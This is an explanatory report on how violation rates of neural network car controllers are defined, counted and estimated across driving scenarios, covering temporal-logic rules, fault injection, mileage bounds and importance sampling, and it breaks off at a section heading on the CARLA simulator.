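# Measuring safety-property violations of neural network controllers across driving scenarios

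## What a safety violation is and how its rate is counted

A neural network controller for a car is a trained program whose output determines how the car steers, brakes and accelerates, or which path it follows. Some driver-assistance systems on sale already use such networks, and researchers build others that drive simulated cars without human help. Engineers train these networks on examples instead of writing out driving rules, so they cannot check the code for a rule that keeps a safe distance. They therefore test the controller in a set of driving situations, usually in a simulator, and count how often it breaks a stated safety rule. The violation rate is this count divided by the number of runs or by the distance driven.

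Before calculating a violation rate, the tester has to choose which rule to apply, how large a breach must be to count, where one breach ends and the next begins, and when a run is over. Each choice can change the rate a good deal even if the controller stays the same.

### The controller and the loop around it

The car, its sensors and the network form a closed loop. Sensors measure the surroundings, the network computes an output from the measurements, the car acts on that output, and the car's new position and speed change the next measurement. A closed-loop test runs this whole loop. Replaying recorded video to a network and comparing its outputs with what a human driver did is an open-loop test, because the network's outputs don't move the car.

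Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) point out in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* that the action that causes a violation may come many steps earlier. For example, a car can approach an obstacle already too fast for its brakes. With invented numbers, a car travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) that brakes at 8 m/s² needs 56 metres to stop. If the network holds that speed until the car is 50 metres from a stationary truck and then brakes fully, the car hits the truck at 10 m/s, two and a half seconds later. The network's mistake was to hold speed over the six metres before it braked, which took about a fifth of a second. Every command after that was correct.

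Two kinds of neural controller are common. One maps a few measured quantities to a command. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) uses a cruise-control network of this kind as a benchmark for tools that try to prove properties of neural controllers. The network takes five inputs: the set speed, the desired time gap, the car's own speed, the distance to the car ahead and the difference between the two cars' speeds. It returns an acceleration command every 0.1 seconds. It has five layers of 20 neurons and fewer than 2,000 adjustable weights.

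The other kind maps camera images to a path. Schmedding, Schowitz and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Resilience Evaluation of Neural Networks within Autonomous Vehicle Software*, tested a research driving agent called Learning by Cheating, whose network has about 21 million weights. The network takes a forward camera image, the car's speed and a route instruction such as "turn left". It outputs five waypoints, which are points on the road that the car should pass through, and a conventional low-level controller converts them into steering, throttle and braking. A network like this may have no internal value for the distance to the car ahead, but the tester can get that distance from the simulator, which records every car's position.

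### Rules as formulas

A safety property is a rule stating that something bad never happens during a run. A violation is an event in which a run breaks the rule. Researchers often write such rules in signal temporal logic, a notation for statements about quantities that change over time. Its building blocks are comparisons, such as "the distance is above zero". Putting the letter $G$ ("globally") in front of a comparison means that it holds at every moment of the run. The letter $F$ ("finally") means that it holds at some moment, and a subscript narrows either one to a time window, so that $G_{[10,\infty)}$ covers everything from the tenth second on. Three common rules then look like this:

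$$G\,(d > 0) \qquad G\,(d_{\text{lead}} \ge \tau\, v) \qquad G\,(|c| \le 2.25)$$

The leftmost property is "no collision", where $d$ is the distance to the nearest object. The middle one is a minimum time gap, which requires that the distance to the car ahead, $d_{\text{lead}}$, never fall below the distance the controlled car covers in $\tau$ seconds at its speed $v$. The last is a lane-keeping rule, where $c$ is the controlled car's sideways distance in metres from the path it should follow.

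Researchers chose the limits in these formulas. Lindemann, Jiang and colleagues (2022) set the 2.25 limit in *Risk of Stochastic Systems for Temporal Logic Specifications* according to how far a conventional expert controller strayed on the same course, so it is not directly based on the width of the lane. Sasaki and colleagues say their cruise-control benchmark is meant to test whether a collision follows when the lead car suddenly brakes, but their formula requires a gap of 10 metres plus 1.4 seconds of travel. At 30 m/s that is 52 metres, so a car that closes to 51 metres breaks the rule even if it never collides.

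A yes-or-no verdict also throws away how close the run came. Signal temporal logic therefore has a companion number, the margin (papers call it "robustness" or "robust semantics"), which gives the amount by which a run keeps or breaks a rule. For the lane-keeping rule it is the smallest value that the spare room reaches during the run:

$$\rho = \min_t \,\bigl(2.25 - |c(t)|\bigr)$$

A run in which the car's worst excursion is 1.9 metres has a margin of +0.35 and keeps the rule, while a run with a worst excursion of 2.6 metres has a margin of −0.35 and breaks it. For a rule that has to hold only at least at one moment in the window, the margin is the largest value in the window instead of the smallest. For two rules joined by "and", it is the smaller of their two margins. A positive margin also guarantees that similar runs keep the rule. In the first example, this covers any run that stays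 within 0.35 metres of the original at every moment.

The units of a margin depend on how the rule is written. A two-second rule has a margin in seconds when written as $d_{\text{lead}}/v \ge 2$ and in metres when written as $d_{\text{lead}} \ge 2v$, although exactly the same runs break it. Joining a lane rule in metres to a gap rule in seconds then means taking the smaller of two margins that can't be compared until they are rescaled.

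Average margins and violation counts can rank controllers differently. Lindemann and colleagues ran four small neural steering controllers 1,000 times each through a double left turn in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator that most of this field uses. The car started up to a metre off the path and at random angles to it. Of the two controllers that received the car's full state, one imitated the expert and broke the 2.25-metre rule in 2.5% of runs. The other, built around a learned safety boundary, broke it in 13.7%. Yet the second had the better average margin: at least 0.38 metres with 99% confidence, against 0.25 for the imitator, with very bad runs capped at −1.25. It usually drove closer to the path but occasionally went badly wrong early in a run, while the car was recovering from an awkward start. When the team applied the same limit only from the tenth second on, the ranking by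 violation rate reversed, because this controller broke the limit in none of its 1,000 runs while the imitator stayed at 2.5%.

### Lane crossings, hazards and accidents

The word "violation" covers events of very different severity. Schmedding and colleagues divide them into lane crossings, hazards and accidents, and later work has kept this division. A lane crossing (they call it a lane invasion) happens as soon as the car crosses into the neighbouring lane by mistake, even barely. A hazard is a dangerous state, and they count two: following the car ahead with less than a set time gap while driving faster than it, and leaving the lane by more than a threshold, for example 0.1 metres, while driving above a set speed. An accident is the collision that a hazard may lead to. The first hazard may lead to a collision with the car ahead, and the second to a collision with roadside objects or cars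 in the next lane.

The violation rate depends heavily on which event is counted, as their runs of OpenPilot, a driver-assistance system that supports more than 250 car models, show. With the network intact, the car crossed a lane line in 10% of runs and never got into a hazard. After the team corrupted two random bits in one of the network's weights, the car crossed a line in 23.4% of runs, got into a hazard in 2.6% and had an accident in 0.1%.

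The share of hazards that lead to accidents also varies between systems. For Learning by Cheating, which has no alerts or safety checks, every hazard in the fault tests ended in an accident. OpenPilot hands control back to the human when its safety checker detects a problem, which happened in about a fifth of the runs with random faults. Schmedding and colleagues attribute its low accident count to these handovers. OpenPilot's 0.1% accident rate therefore depends in good part on a human driver, and is hard to compare with the rate of a system that drives alone.

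The following-distance hazard requires the car to be faster than the one ahead, so steadily tailgating half a second behind does not count as a hazard until the car starts to close in. The threshold also matters. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give 2.5 seconds as an example in *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*. At 35 mph, the speed at which their tests begin, that is 39 metres. The formula in the cruise-control benchmark, 10 metres plus 1.4 seconds, gives 32 metres at the same speed. A car closing in from 35 metres back would therefore violate only the 2.5-second threshold.

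Rates for different hazards can't be added together. In one of the fault tests by Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, which pushed the car to accelerate and steer right at once, 52.5% of runs had a following-distance hazard and 75% had a lane-departure hazard. These add up to more than 100% because a car can leave its lane while it is too close to the one ahead.

### Scenarios, with a cut-in as the example

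*Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer, 2018) proposes three levels of detail for describing the situation a rule applies to. A functional scenario is a description in words, such as "a car in the next lane cuts in ahead". A logical scenario expresses that description as parameters, each with a range of values and optionally a probability distribution over the range. A concrete scenario picks one value from every range, which a simulator needs before it can run the scenario. A concrete scenario with pass and fail criteria is called a test case in *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* (2020), which takes the term from an international safety standard.

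Researchers choose different parameters even for a common scenario such as a cut-in. *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) uses the gap at the moment of the cut-in, the speed of the car under test, and the ratio of the other car's speed to that speed. In *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024), one of the versions resembles the United Nations rule for automated lane keeping and uses the two cars' starting speeds and the sideways speed of the car cutting in. *Finding Needles in Haystack* (2023) fixes the tested car's speed at 60 km/h and varies the other car's starting distance, its relative speed and the moment it changes lanes. A test that varies only the gap and the forward speeds cannot show what happens when the other car swerves in abruptly.

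The version with the gap and the speed ratio becomes a logical scenario when each parameter is given a range, for example a gap of 5 to 40 metres, a speed of 20 to 35 m/s and a ratio of 0.6 to 1. One concrete scenario within these ranges has a gap of 20 metres, a speed of 30 m/s and a ratio of 0.8. The other car then drives at 24 m/s, so the gap shrinks by 6 metres every second and, without braking, the cars touch after 3.3 seconds. Gentle braking at 0.9 m/s² is enough to prevent the collision. Another, equally valid concrete scenario has the same speed but a gap of 5 metres and a ratio of 0.6. The car must then slow by 12 m/s before the gap closes, which takes 14.4 m/s². Ordinary tyres can't deliver that on a dry road, so even a perfect controller would crash.

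A scenario suite is the fixed set of concrete scenarios on which a tester compares controllers. The violation rate over a suite depends heavily on how many of its scenarios are ones where no controller could avoid a violation. To estimate the rate on ordinary roads, the tester also needs to know how often each scenario occurs there. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) includes these frequencies in its probability of failure per scenario.

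In the easy cut-in, the gap when the other car arrives is 20 metres at 30 m/s, or 0.67 seconds, so a 1.4-second rule is already broken before the network can react. Counting this as a violation would blame the controller for the other driver's behaviour. The rule $G_{[5,\infty)}(d_{\text{lead}} \ge 1.4\,v)$, with time measured from the cut-in, avoids this by giving the controller five seconds to reopen the gap. Someone also has to choose the length of that window.

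*On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two meanings of "concrete scenario": the starting conditions and settings before a run, and the complete record of where every car went during it. Only the first meaning works for comparing controllers, because two networks can start from the same gap and speeds, but their records diverge as soon as they brake differently. In this report, a concrete scenario is what a tester fixes beforehand, and a run is what results. One concrete scenario can yield several different runs because simulators have some randomness. For this reason, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues repeated each combination of scenario and fault type 20 times, for a total of 400 runs across four scenarios and five fault types.

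### Counting

Most of the rates in use go back to a handful of definitions. Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2019), in *AVFI*, a short paper on a tool for testing self-driving software with deliberate faults, counted traffic violations per kilometre, a category that includes lane violations, driving on the kerb and collisions, and accidents per kilometre, which are the collisions alone. They also recorded the mission success rate, the percentage of trips that the car finished within a fixed time, and the time to traffic violation, which runs from the moment of the fault to the violation it produces. Later fault studies mostly report the share of runs with at least one hazard or accident. (Benchmark suites for end-to-end driving often fold progress and infractions together into a single driving score.) In formulas:

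$$\text{share of runs} = \frac{\text{runs with at least one violation}}{\text{all runs}} \qquad\quad \text{violations per km} = \frac{\text{all violations}}{\text{kilometres driven}}$$

Counting runs and counting events can give very different violation rates for the same driving, and both can be correct. In an invented log, a controller drives 100 runs of one kilometre each. In 96 runs there is no violation. In three, the car leaves its lane once. In the remaining run, it leaves its lane four times and then hits another car at the end of the kilometre. Four of the 100 runs contain a violation, so the share is 4%. There are seven lane departures and one collision in total, or 8 events per 100 km. The collision rate is 1% of runs, or one per 100 km.

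The eight events fell in only four runs because one run had five of them. If each event had occurred in a different run, the share of runs with a violation would have been 8% instead of 4%, but the events per kilometre would have been the same. The share of runs therefore better measures how often a trip goes wrong, while events per kilometre better measures how much goes wrong in total. Few papers report both, though doing so would let readers see the clustering.

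The rate also depends on when a run ends. Schmedding and colleagues stop a run at the first accident, as do Zhao, Zhang and colleagues. Suppose the collision in the invented log happens after 500 metres instead of at the end, and the four lane departures still come before it. If the test stops there, the log holds the same 8 events over 99.5 km. If the simulator lets the damaged car continue, it might scrape two more objects and leave its lane three more times before it completes the kilometre.

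| How the crash run ends | Events | Distance | Events per 100 km | Collisions per 100 km | Runs with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision at the end of the kilometre | 8 | 100 km | 8 | 1 | 4% |
| Collision at 500 m, run stops | 8 | 99.5 km | 8.04 | 1.01 | 4% |
| Collision at 500 m, run continues | 13 | 100 km | 13 | 3 | 4% |

Stopping a run at a crash is sensible, since the car's behaviour afterwards reveals little, but it can distort comparisons between controllers. For example, a controller that never crashes and leaves its lane once every 10 km on average has about ten lane departures over 100 one-kilometre runs. A second controller, identical except that it crashes after 200 metres in half of its runs, covers only 60 km and has about six. The second controller therefore looks better at staying in its lane when departures are counted per run, while counting per kilometre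 correctly gives both the same rate.

For the same reason, one kind of accident can prevent another. In the tests by Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, faults that pushed the steering to the right led to a side collision in 87.5% of runs and to a forward collision in none, although 15% of the runs had a following-distance hazard. The side collisions came about three seconds after the fault, on average. A car that has already hit something at the roadside can no longer hit the car ahead, so the lack of forward collisions is weak evidence that such faults don't affect forward safety.

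Time to violation needs similar care, because it is defined only for runs that have a violation. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues compared two ways of picking which bits to corrupt in a newer version of OpenPilot. Bits chosen at random from the network's 50 most important weights led to a hazard after 0.79 seconds on average, compared with 2.83 seconds for bits found by a search for the most damaging ones. The search was more dangerous despite the longer time, because it produced a lane-departure hazard in half of its runs, while the random choice produced a hazard in only one of 40 (2.5%).

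The number of violations depends on what counts as one event. The simulations in that study advance in steps of about 10 milliseconds, so a lane departure that lasts three seconds fills 300 steps, but it would be absurd to count it as 300 violations. A car that crosses the line and returns six times in those three seconds could fairly be counted as departing six times or once. The usual remedy is to set a minimum pause between events, and readers need to know its length to interpret a rate of violations per kilometre. The share of runs with a violation avoids this problem, which is one good reason to prefer it.

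### Nominal, faulty and fault-tolerant controllers

A violation rate is more informative when compared with a second rate from the same suite. The nominal controller is the trained network with no fault and no added protection. The faulty controller is the same network with a deliberately introduced fault, a practice engineers call fault injection. Jha and colleagues sort the faults into four classes. Data faults alter sensor data, for instance by corrupting the camera image. Hardware faults flip or freeze bits in processors and communication links. Timing faults delay, drop or reorder messages. Machine-learning faults add noise to the network's weights. A timing fault can be severe even when every output is correct. Jha and colleagues' simulator ran at 15 frames a second, so delaying the network's output by 30 frames meant that the car acted on decisions two seconds old.

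A run with no injected fault, often called a golden run, supplies the baseline. A faulty controller's violation rate means little without one, because the controller may also commit violations when there is no fault, as OpenPilot does when it crosses lane lines. If OpenPilot crosses a line in 10% of fault-free runs, then some of the 23.4% under random faults would have happened anyway. The comparison is fair only if all other conditions stay the same. Schmedding and colleagues used the same map, starting and goal positions, initial speed, weather and simulator random seed for every fault.

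A fault-tolerant controller is a network combined with some means of correcting, detecting or overriding the effects of faults. The protection can be inside the network, as with Ranger, a method that Schmedding and colleagues added to Learning by Cheating. Ranger records the normal range of the network's internal values during fault-free runs, then clips any later value outside that range to the nearest limit. The protection can also be a safety layer, a separate and usually simpler component outside the network that checks or replaces its commands. OpenPilot instead alerts the driver and hands back control. Any of these protections can also change how the car drives when there is no fault, for example by clipping a value that may have been a correct response to an unusual scene, so the protected controller needs its own fault-free run.

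In this report, "faulty" always means that someone injected a fault. Santa Cruz, Ferlez and Shoukry (2021), in *Safe-by-Repair*, instead use the word for a car-steering network that they trained on corrupted data and then repaired by adjusting its weights to remove the unsafe behaviour. Kresse and colleagues likewise repair controllers that could not pass a safety proof after training. In both cases the hardware runs the network correctly, and the problem comes from training. A badly trained network with no injected fault is a nominal controller with a high violation rate.

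## 2016 to 2020: from counting miles to choosing scenarios

Until about 2016, the obvious way to measure how often a self-driving car breaks a safety rule was to drive it on real roads and count the violations. Engineers already tested driver-assistance systems over many kilometres of test track and public road, so it seemed that enough miles of driving would also show that a self-driving car was safe.

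In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the policy research institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated that demonstrating safety with respect to deaths would take at least 275 million miles of driving. By then, Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode and had 11 crashes, and developers had presented figures of this kind to the US Congress.

### The zero-failure bound

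The calculation starts from the best possible outcome, a test with no failures at all. Suppose that a car has the same small probability $p$ of a fatal crash in every mile, and that one mile has no influence on the next. The probability of a clean mile is then $1-p$, and the probability of $n$ clean miles in a row is $(1-p)^n$. If the car is dangerous, a long clean record would be a surprising piece of luck. By convention, statisticians rule out any $p$ that would make the record less than 5% likely. The borderline case is

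$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

The shortcut on the right works because $\ln 0.05$ is almost exactly −3 and $\ln(1-p)$ is almost $-p$ when $p$ is small. The United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013, so $p$ is $1.09 \times 10^{-8}$ and $n$ is 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance. If one death occurred during the test, the fleet would need to drive about 435 million miles.

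A clean record of that length would only show that the car is probably no worse than a human driver. Kalra and Paddock also calculated the distance needed to estimate the car's failure rate to within 20%, and to show that it is 20% better than the human rate:

| Goal (95% confidence) | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show a rate no worse than the human one, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
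| Estimate the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Show a rate 20% better than the human one | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The distances in the middle row are so long because precision depends on the number of failures a tester sees. Estimating a failure rate to within 20% requires about 96 failures, and at the human fatality rate, 96 deaths occur over 8.8 billion miles. A safer car has fewer failures per mile, so measuring its rate takes even more miles.

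The figures for crashes look more promising. One member of a mailing list for safety engineers concluded from the report's graph that about a million miles would be enough, or 100 cars driving for a year. Thomas (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, replied that the cars must meet the same range and frequency of conditions as the human drivers. A million crash-free miles driven mostly in dry, quiet suburbs would be weak evidence of safety on a motorway in freezing rain.

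The same formula applies to a scenario suite, with runs in place of miles. If a neural controller completes 220 runs without a violation, the 95% upper confidence limit on its violation rate $p$ is $1 - 0.05^{1/220}$, or about 1.4%. A controller that broke the rule in one run out of 74 on average would still have a 5% chance of completing all 220 without a violation. If each run is a kilometre long and the rule is "no collision", that upper limit is more than 11,000 times the rate of reported crashes among human drivers.

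Even the 1.4% limit holds only if the runs are random, independent samples of the driving that the tester wants to know about. In many suites, someone chose the scenarios by hand, so the runs are not random samples. Repeated runs may not be independent either. If the 220 runs are 20 repeats of 11 scenarios, and the simulator gives nearly the same result every time, the evidence is closer to that from 11 runs, and 11 runs without a violation only limit the violation rate to about 24%.

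### The same limit in 1993

None of this was new to software engineers. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, had worked through the problem for aircraft, where a common requirement was fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. They considered an observer who has no prior opinion about the program and has watched it run for $t_0$ hours without failing. For this observer, the probability that it will run for another $t$ hours without failing is

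$$R(t) = \frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 without one is one half. To have an even chance of a billion more failure-free hours, a single machine would first have to run for a billion hours without a failure, which is about 114,000 years.

They also pointed out that fixing a fault may introduce a new one, so the tester needs a long run without failures after each fix to regain confidence. This matters a lot for neural controllers because developers retrain them often, and a retrained network may fail where the old one did not.

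Littlewood and Strigini concluded that an assessor who wants assurance of very high reliability needs strong evidence from outside the test. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they later objected to a common misreading, that they had set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show. The limit depends on the budget and on what else engineers know about the system.

### Adding evidence from before the test

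In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako, Strigini and colleagues (2020) worked out how to add such evidence for self-driving cars without overstating it. In ordinary Bayesian statistics, an assessor first states how probable every possible failure rate is, then updates these probabilities with the test results. Few assessors can justify such a complete distribution, and when a test has no failures, the parts they made up can largely determine the answer.

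Conservative Bayesian inference requires the assessor to state only a belief that they can defend, such as "I am 90% sure that this car's fatality rate is at most one hundredth of the human rate". Many prior distributions fit that belief, and the method uses the one that gives the least favourable result.

If the test has no deaths, this worst curve has just two spikes. The 90% sits at exactly one hundredth of the human rate, the highest rate that the stated belief allows. The other 10% sits just above the human rate, because a car that is barely worse than a human is the hardest kind of unsafe car to expose. The clean miles then have to tell these two cars apart. Write $\theta$ for the prior confidence, $\varepsilon$ for the rate it refers to, $p$ for the human rate and $n$ for the number of clean miles. Odds of 19 to 1 are the same as 95% confidence, so the requirement is

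$$\frac{\theta}{1-\theta}\; e^{(p-\varepsilon)\,n} \;\ge\; 19$$

An assessor who is 90% sure starts at odds of 9 to 1 and only has to multiply them by about 2.1. That takes 69 million miles, a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's figure. An assessor who is only 10% sure starts at odds of 1 to 9 and has to multiply them by 171. That takes 476 million miles, well above Kalra and Paddock's figure.

The saving comes from the prior belief, so the method is only as good as the grounds for that belief. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a simple safety layer with no machine learning, which engineers can verify by conventional means, could provide those grounds. Without such a layer, it is hard to see how a developer could defend 90% confidence that a neural controller is a hundred times safer than a person.

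A death during the test changes the result sharply. To claim a rate of about 4 deaths per billion miles after one death, a Bayesian who starts by treating all rates as equally likely needs 1.15 billion miles. The conservative method needs 3.9 billion, even with 90% prior confidence. Its worst-case prior now puts that 90% probability at the lowest rate Zhao and colleagues allow, one death in $10^{15}$ miles, which they chose because tyres and engines can fail even on a perfectly driven car. A car that safe would almost never have a death during the test, so the death is strong evidence against that rate. The result therefore depends heavily on the floor. With a floor of one in $10^{12}$, the same calculation would give about 2.2 billion miles, and no road test could show which floor is right.

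The method also covers a new software version. Suppose the old version has driven the 69 million clean miles, and the assessor is 99% sure that the new one is no worse. The new version then needs another 19 million miles. If the assessor is only 80% sure, it needs 170 million, more than the old version did, because the strong belief about one hundredth of the human rate applied only to the old version. The same numbers apply when an unchanged car moves to a new city.

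Simulated miles are much cheaper than real ones. By 2020 Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, had driven more than 20 million autonomous miles on roads and more than 10 billion in simulation, exceeding the 8.8 billion miles in the table above. But Littlewood and Strigini had said of software testing in general that once tests become cheap, the doubt shifts to whether the test equipment and the pass-or-fail judgement can be trusted. Also, nothing difficult happens in most simulated miles, just as in most real ones.

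### From miles to scenarios

The alternative was to skip the uneventful miles and test the difficult moments directly, which required agreement on how to define those moments. *Defining and Substantiating the Terms Scene, Situation, and Scenario for Automated Driving* (Ulbrich, Menzel and colleagues, 2015) found the existing definitions vague or contradictory. One allowed a scene to last several seconds, for example while a car overtakes, which made it unclear exactly when one scene ended and the next began. The paper defines a scene as a snapshot of the road, everything on it, and the state and abilities of each participant. It defines a scenario as a sequence of scenes that develops from an initial scene through actions and events.

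The functional, logical and concrete levels came out of conflicting practical needs. Menzel and colleagues examined an international standard for the safety of vehicle electronics and found that experts looking for hazards need functional scenarios, engineers writing technical requirements need logical ones, and test rigs need concrete ones. They also acknowledged that known methods for choosing concrete values, such as testing at the edges of each range, do not give a meaningful measure of how much of the range a test has covered. This problem is still open.

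PEGASUS, a German project that ran from 2016 to 2019 with carmakers, suppliers and research institutes, built a full procedure on these ideas. Its example system, described in Form (2018), was a "highway chauffeur" that drives on motorways at up to 130 km/h, follows traffic through jams and changes lanes. The driver may do something else but has to take over when prompted. The project centred on a database of relevant traffic scenarios, which Pütz, Zlocki and colleagues proposed as a way to reduce the testing needed before release. Zlocki (2019) describes how the database takes in recordings from field trials, test drives and accident records, finds the traffic events in them, sorts these into logical scenarios, and estimates the distribution of each parameter's values. Testers then draw concrete scenarios from it for simulators and test tracks. Most of the tests run in simulation, and the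 team repeated some of them on a test track to check the simulator. The procedure ends with a written argument that the system is safe, which supports a decision about release.

Japan had a similar project, SAKURA, from 2018 to 2021, and Japanese work of this kind contributed to the international standard ISO 34502, published in 2022. The standard describes a scenario-based safety evaluation for cars that drive themselves without constant supervision. It groups critical scenarios by whether the trouble comes from other road users, the car's perception, or the control of the vehicle, for instance on a slippery road. The aim is for the car to avoid collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable.

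A suite built this way can expose in an afternoon a weakness that a road fleet might not encounter for years. But its violation rate depends on how many dangerous scenarios the tester included. Testers can correct for this using the parameter distributions in a database like that of PEGASUS.

### Importance sampling

The quantity of interest is the probability of a violation in real traffic. Write $p(x)$ for how often concrete scenario $x$ occurs on the road, and $P(A \mid x)$ for the probability that the controller breaks the rule in it. The violation rate on the road is then the average over all scenarios, weighted by how often they occur:

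$$\mu = \sum_x P(A \mid x)\, p(x)$$

The direct way to estimate $\mu$ is to draw scenarios at random in their natural proportions and count violations, which is the simulated version of driving miles. The relative error of this estimate is about $1/\sqrt{n\mu}$ for $n$ runs, so rare violations take many runs to measure. Innes and Ramamoorthy (2022) calculate in *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling* that estimating the rate of a one-in-a-million violation with a 1% error takes ten billion runs.

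Importance sampling gets around this by drawing scenarios from a different distribution, $q(x)$, in which the dangerous ones are common. The tester runs the controller in each, then multiplies each violation by $p(x)/q(x)$ before taking the average:

$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} P(A \mid x_i)\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

The weight $p(x)/q(x)$ cancels the bias the tester introduced, so a scenario that comes up 40 times as often in the test as on the road counts for one fortieth each time.

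In an invented example, a tester simulates 1,000 cut-ins. On the road, 99% of cut-ins are ordinary, 0.99% are tight and 0.01% are very tight. The controller never breaks the rule in the ordinary ones, but it does in 1% of the tight ones and 20% of the very tight ones. The tester does not know these figures and uses most of the runs on the dangerous cut-ins.

| Cut-in | Share on the road, $p$ | Share in the test, $q$ | Weight, $p/q$ | Runs | Violations | Violations × weight |
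|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99% | 20% | 4.95 | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| Tight | 0.99% | 40% | 0.02475 | 400 | 4 | 0.099 |
| Very tight | 0.01% | 40% | 0.00025 | 400 | 80 | 0.020 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | | 1,000 | 84 | 0.119 |

Dividing 0.119 by 1,000 runs gives 0.000119, or about 1.2 violations per 10,000 cut-ins, which is the true rate. The unweighted share, 84 out of 1,000, is about 700 times higher. If the tester had drawn 1,000 cut-ins in natural proportions, there would have been an 89% chance of seeing no violations. Reducing the error to 10% takes about 840,000 runs with natural proportions and about 17,000 with these weights. Larger gains are possible. *Evaluation Uncertainty in Data-Driven Self-Driving Testing* (Huang, Arief and colleagues, 2019) cites a study in which importance sampling reached the same accuracy with a thousandth of the runs.

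The table also shows that the group with the most violations isn't necessarily the most informative. The very tight cut-ins produced 80 of the 84 violations, but 83% of the estimate comes from the four in the tight group. With two violations there instead of four, the estimate would have dropped by about 40%. The tester would have done better to move runs from the very tight group to the tight one, though this is hard to know in advance.

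### When the weights mislead

The calculation needs $p(x)$, which testers can only estimate from recorded driving, and rare events have the fewest recordings. If 2% of real cut-ins were tight instead of 0.99%, the true rate in the example would be 2.2 per 10,000 instead of 1.2, even though the controller would have driven identically in every run. Huang and colleagues show that a confidence interval that ignores this uncertainty is likely to be too narrow. They resample the driving data many times, fit a new $p(x)$ to each version, and recalculate the weights for the runs already done, which requires no extra simulation. The spread of the results shows how much the estimate depends on the data. The method still needs a reasonable amount of data. In a check with a known distribution, the simplest version of their 95% interval contained the true parameter only 85% of the time with 10 data points,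 and 94% with 100. The method also assumes that the true distribution has the mathematical shape the tester chose, so if real drivers cut in abruptly more often than any curve of that shape allows, resampling will not reveal it.

A violation in a rarely sampled group of scenarios distorts the estimate more. Suppose the controller in the example also breaks the rule in one in 5,000 ordinary cut-ins, for instance when low sun shines into the camera. The true rate is then about 3.2 per 10,000, mostly from ordinary cut-ins. But the test has only 200 ordinary runs, so 96% of the time it misses this weakness and still gives an estimate of about 1.2. Otherwise it usually catches one such violation, which is multiplied by 4.95 and raises the estimate to about 51 per 10,000, 16 times the true rate. Including a larger share of ordinary scenarios in the test limits how large any weight can get, but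 it also means more uneventful runs.

Adding parameters makes both problems worse. A grid with ten values for each of six parameters has a million concrete scenarios. If chance enters at every time step, as when a camera may or may not detect the car ahead, the weight of a run is a product of one factor per time step. Factors of 1.2 multiply to more than 80 million over 100 time steps, so a few runs can outweigh all the others.

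Innes and Ramamoorthy encountered this problem with an automatic braking system in CARLA. The simulated car followed 15 metres behind another at 70 km/h until the car in front stopped. An obstacle detector, a neural network trained on photographs of real traffic, decided whether to brake. Simulated images look different from photographs, so Innes and Ramamoorthy replaced the detector with a small model that gives the probability that the detector would find a vehicle at a given distance, angle and degree of concealment. They counted any gap under two metres as a crash.

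None of 10,000 ordinary runs crashed. With a simple hand-made $q$, 77 of 100 runs crashed, and the weighted estimate was about $3 \times 10^{-48}$. The adaptive method starts near the natural distribution and shifts towards danger in ten stages, learning at each stage from the runs that came closest to a crash. With it, 52 of 100 runs crashed, and the estimate was about $5 \times 10^{-15}$, higher by a factor of more than $10^{33}$. The hand-made $q$ had produced crashes that would practically never happen and missed the less improbable ones. Its standard error was only 18% of the estimate, so its own results gave no sign of the problem. The higher estimate is more believable because a correctly weighted estimate can be far too low most of the time but only rarely far too high. The probability on a real road could still be much larger than $10^{-15}$, because the model treats missed detections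 as independent, whereas a detector that misses a truck in one frame will probably miss it in the next for the same reason.

Random sampling of any kind is too erratic when only five or ten tests are possible, as may be the case on a real test track. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Few-Shot Scenario Testing for Autonomous Vehicles Based on Neighborhood Coverage and Similarity*, instead calculate a small fixed set of scenarios. Each chosen scenario stands for all the scenarios that resemble it more than any other in the set, and its weight is how often that group occurs on the road. They search for the set that minimizes the worst error across a family of simple driving models whose true crash rates they can compute. In tests on cut-ins, described by the gap and the closing speed, the average error was clearly smaller than with the usual sampling methods, and the advantage was greatest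 for the smallest sets. The guarantee on the error holds only if the car under test behaves like some member of the family, so it doesn't cover a neural controller that brakes for shadows when none of the simple models does. Zhao and colleagues (2025) raised the broader question of how much risk remains after any amount of scenario testing.

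## 2017 to 2019: the first violation counts for neural drivers, with and without faults

Weighted sampling needs a simulator that can run a scenario thousands of times and record every rule violation. Before 2017, few research groups had one for city driving. Open-source racing simulators had no pedestrians, junctions or traffic rules. Commercial games such as Grand Theft Auto V looked realistic but gave researchers little control over the scene and no detailed record of traffic violations. Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues (2017) described a free alternative in *CARLA*.

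### What CARLA recorded, and how it scored drivers

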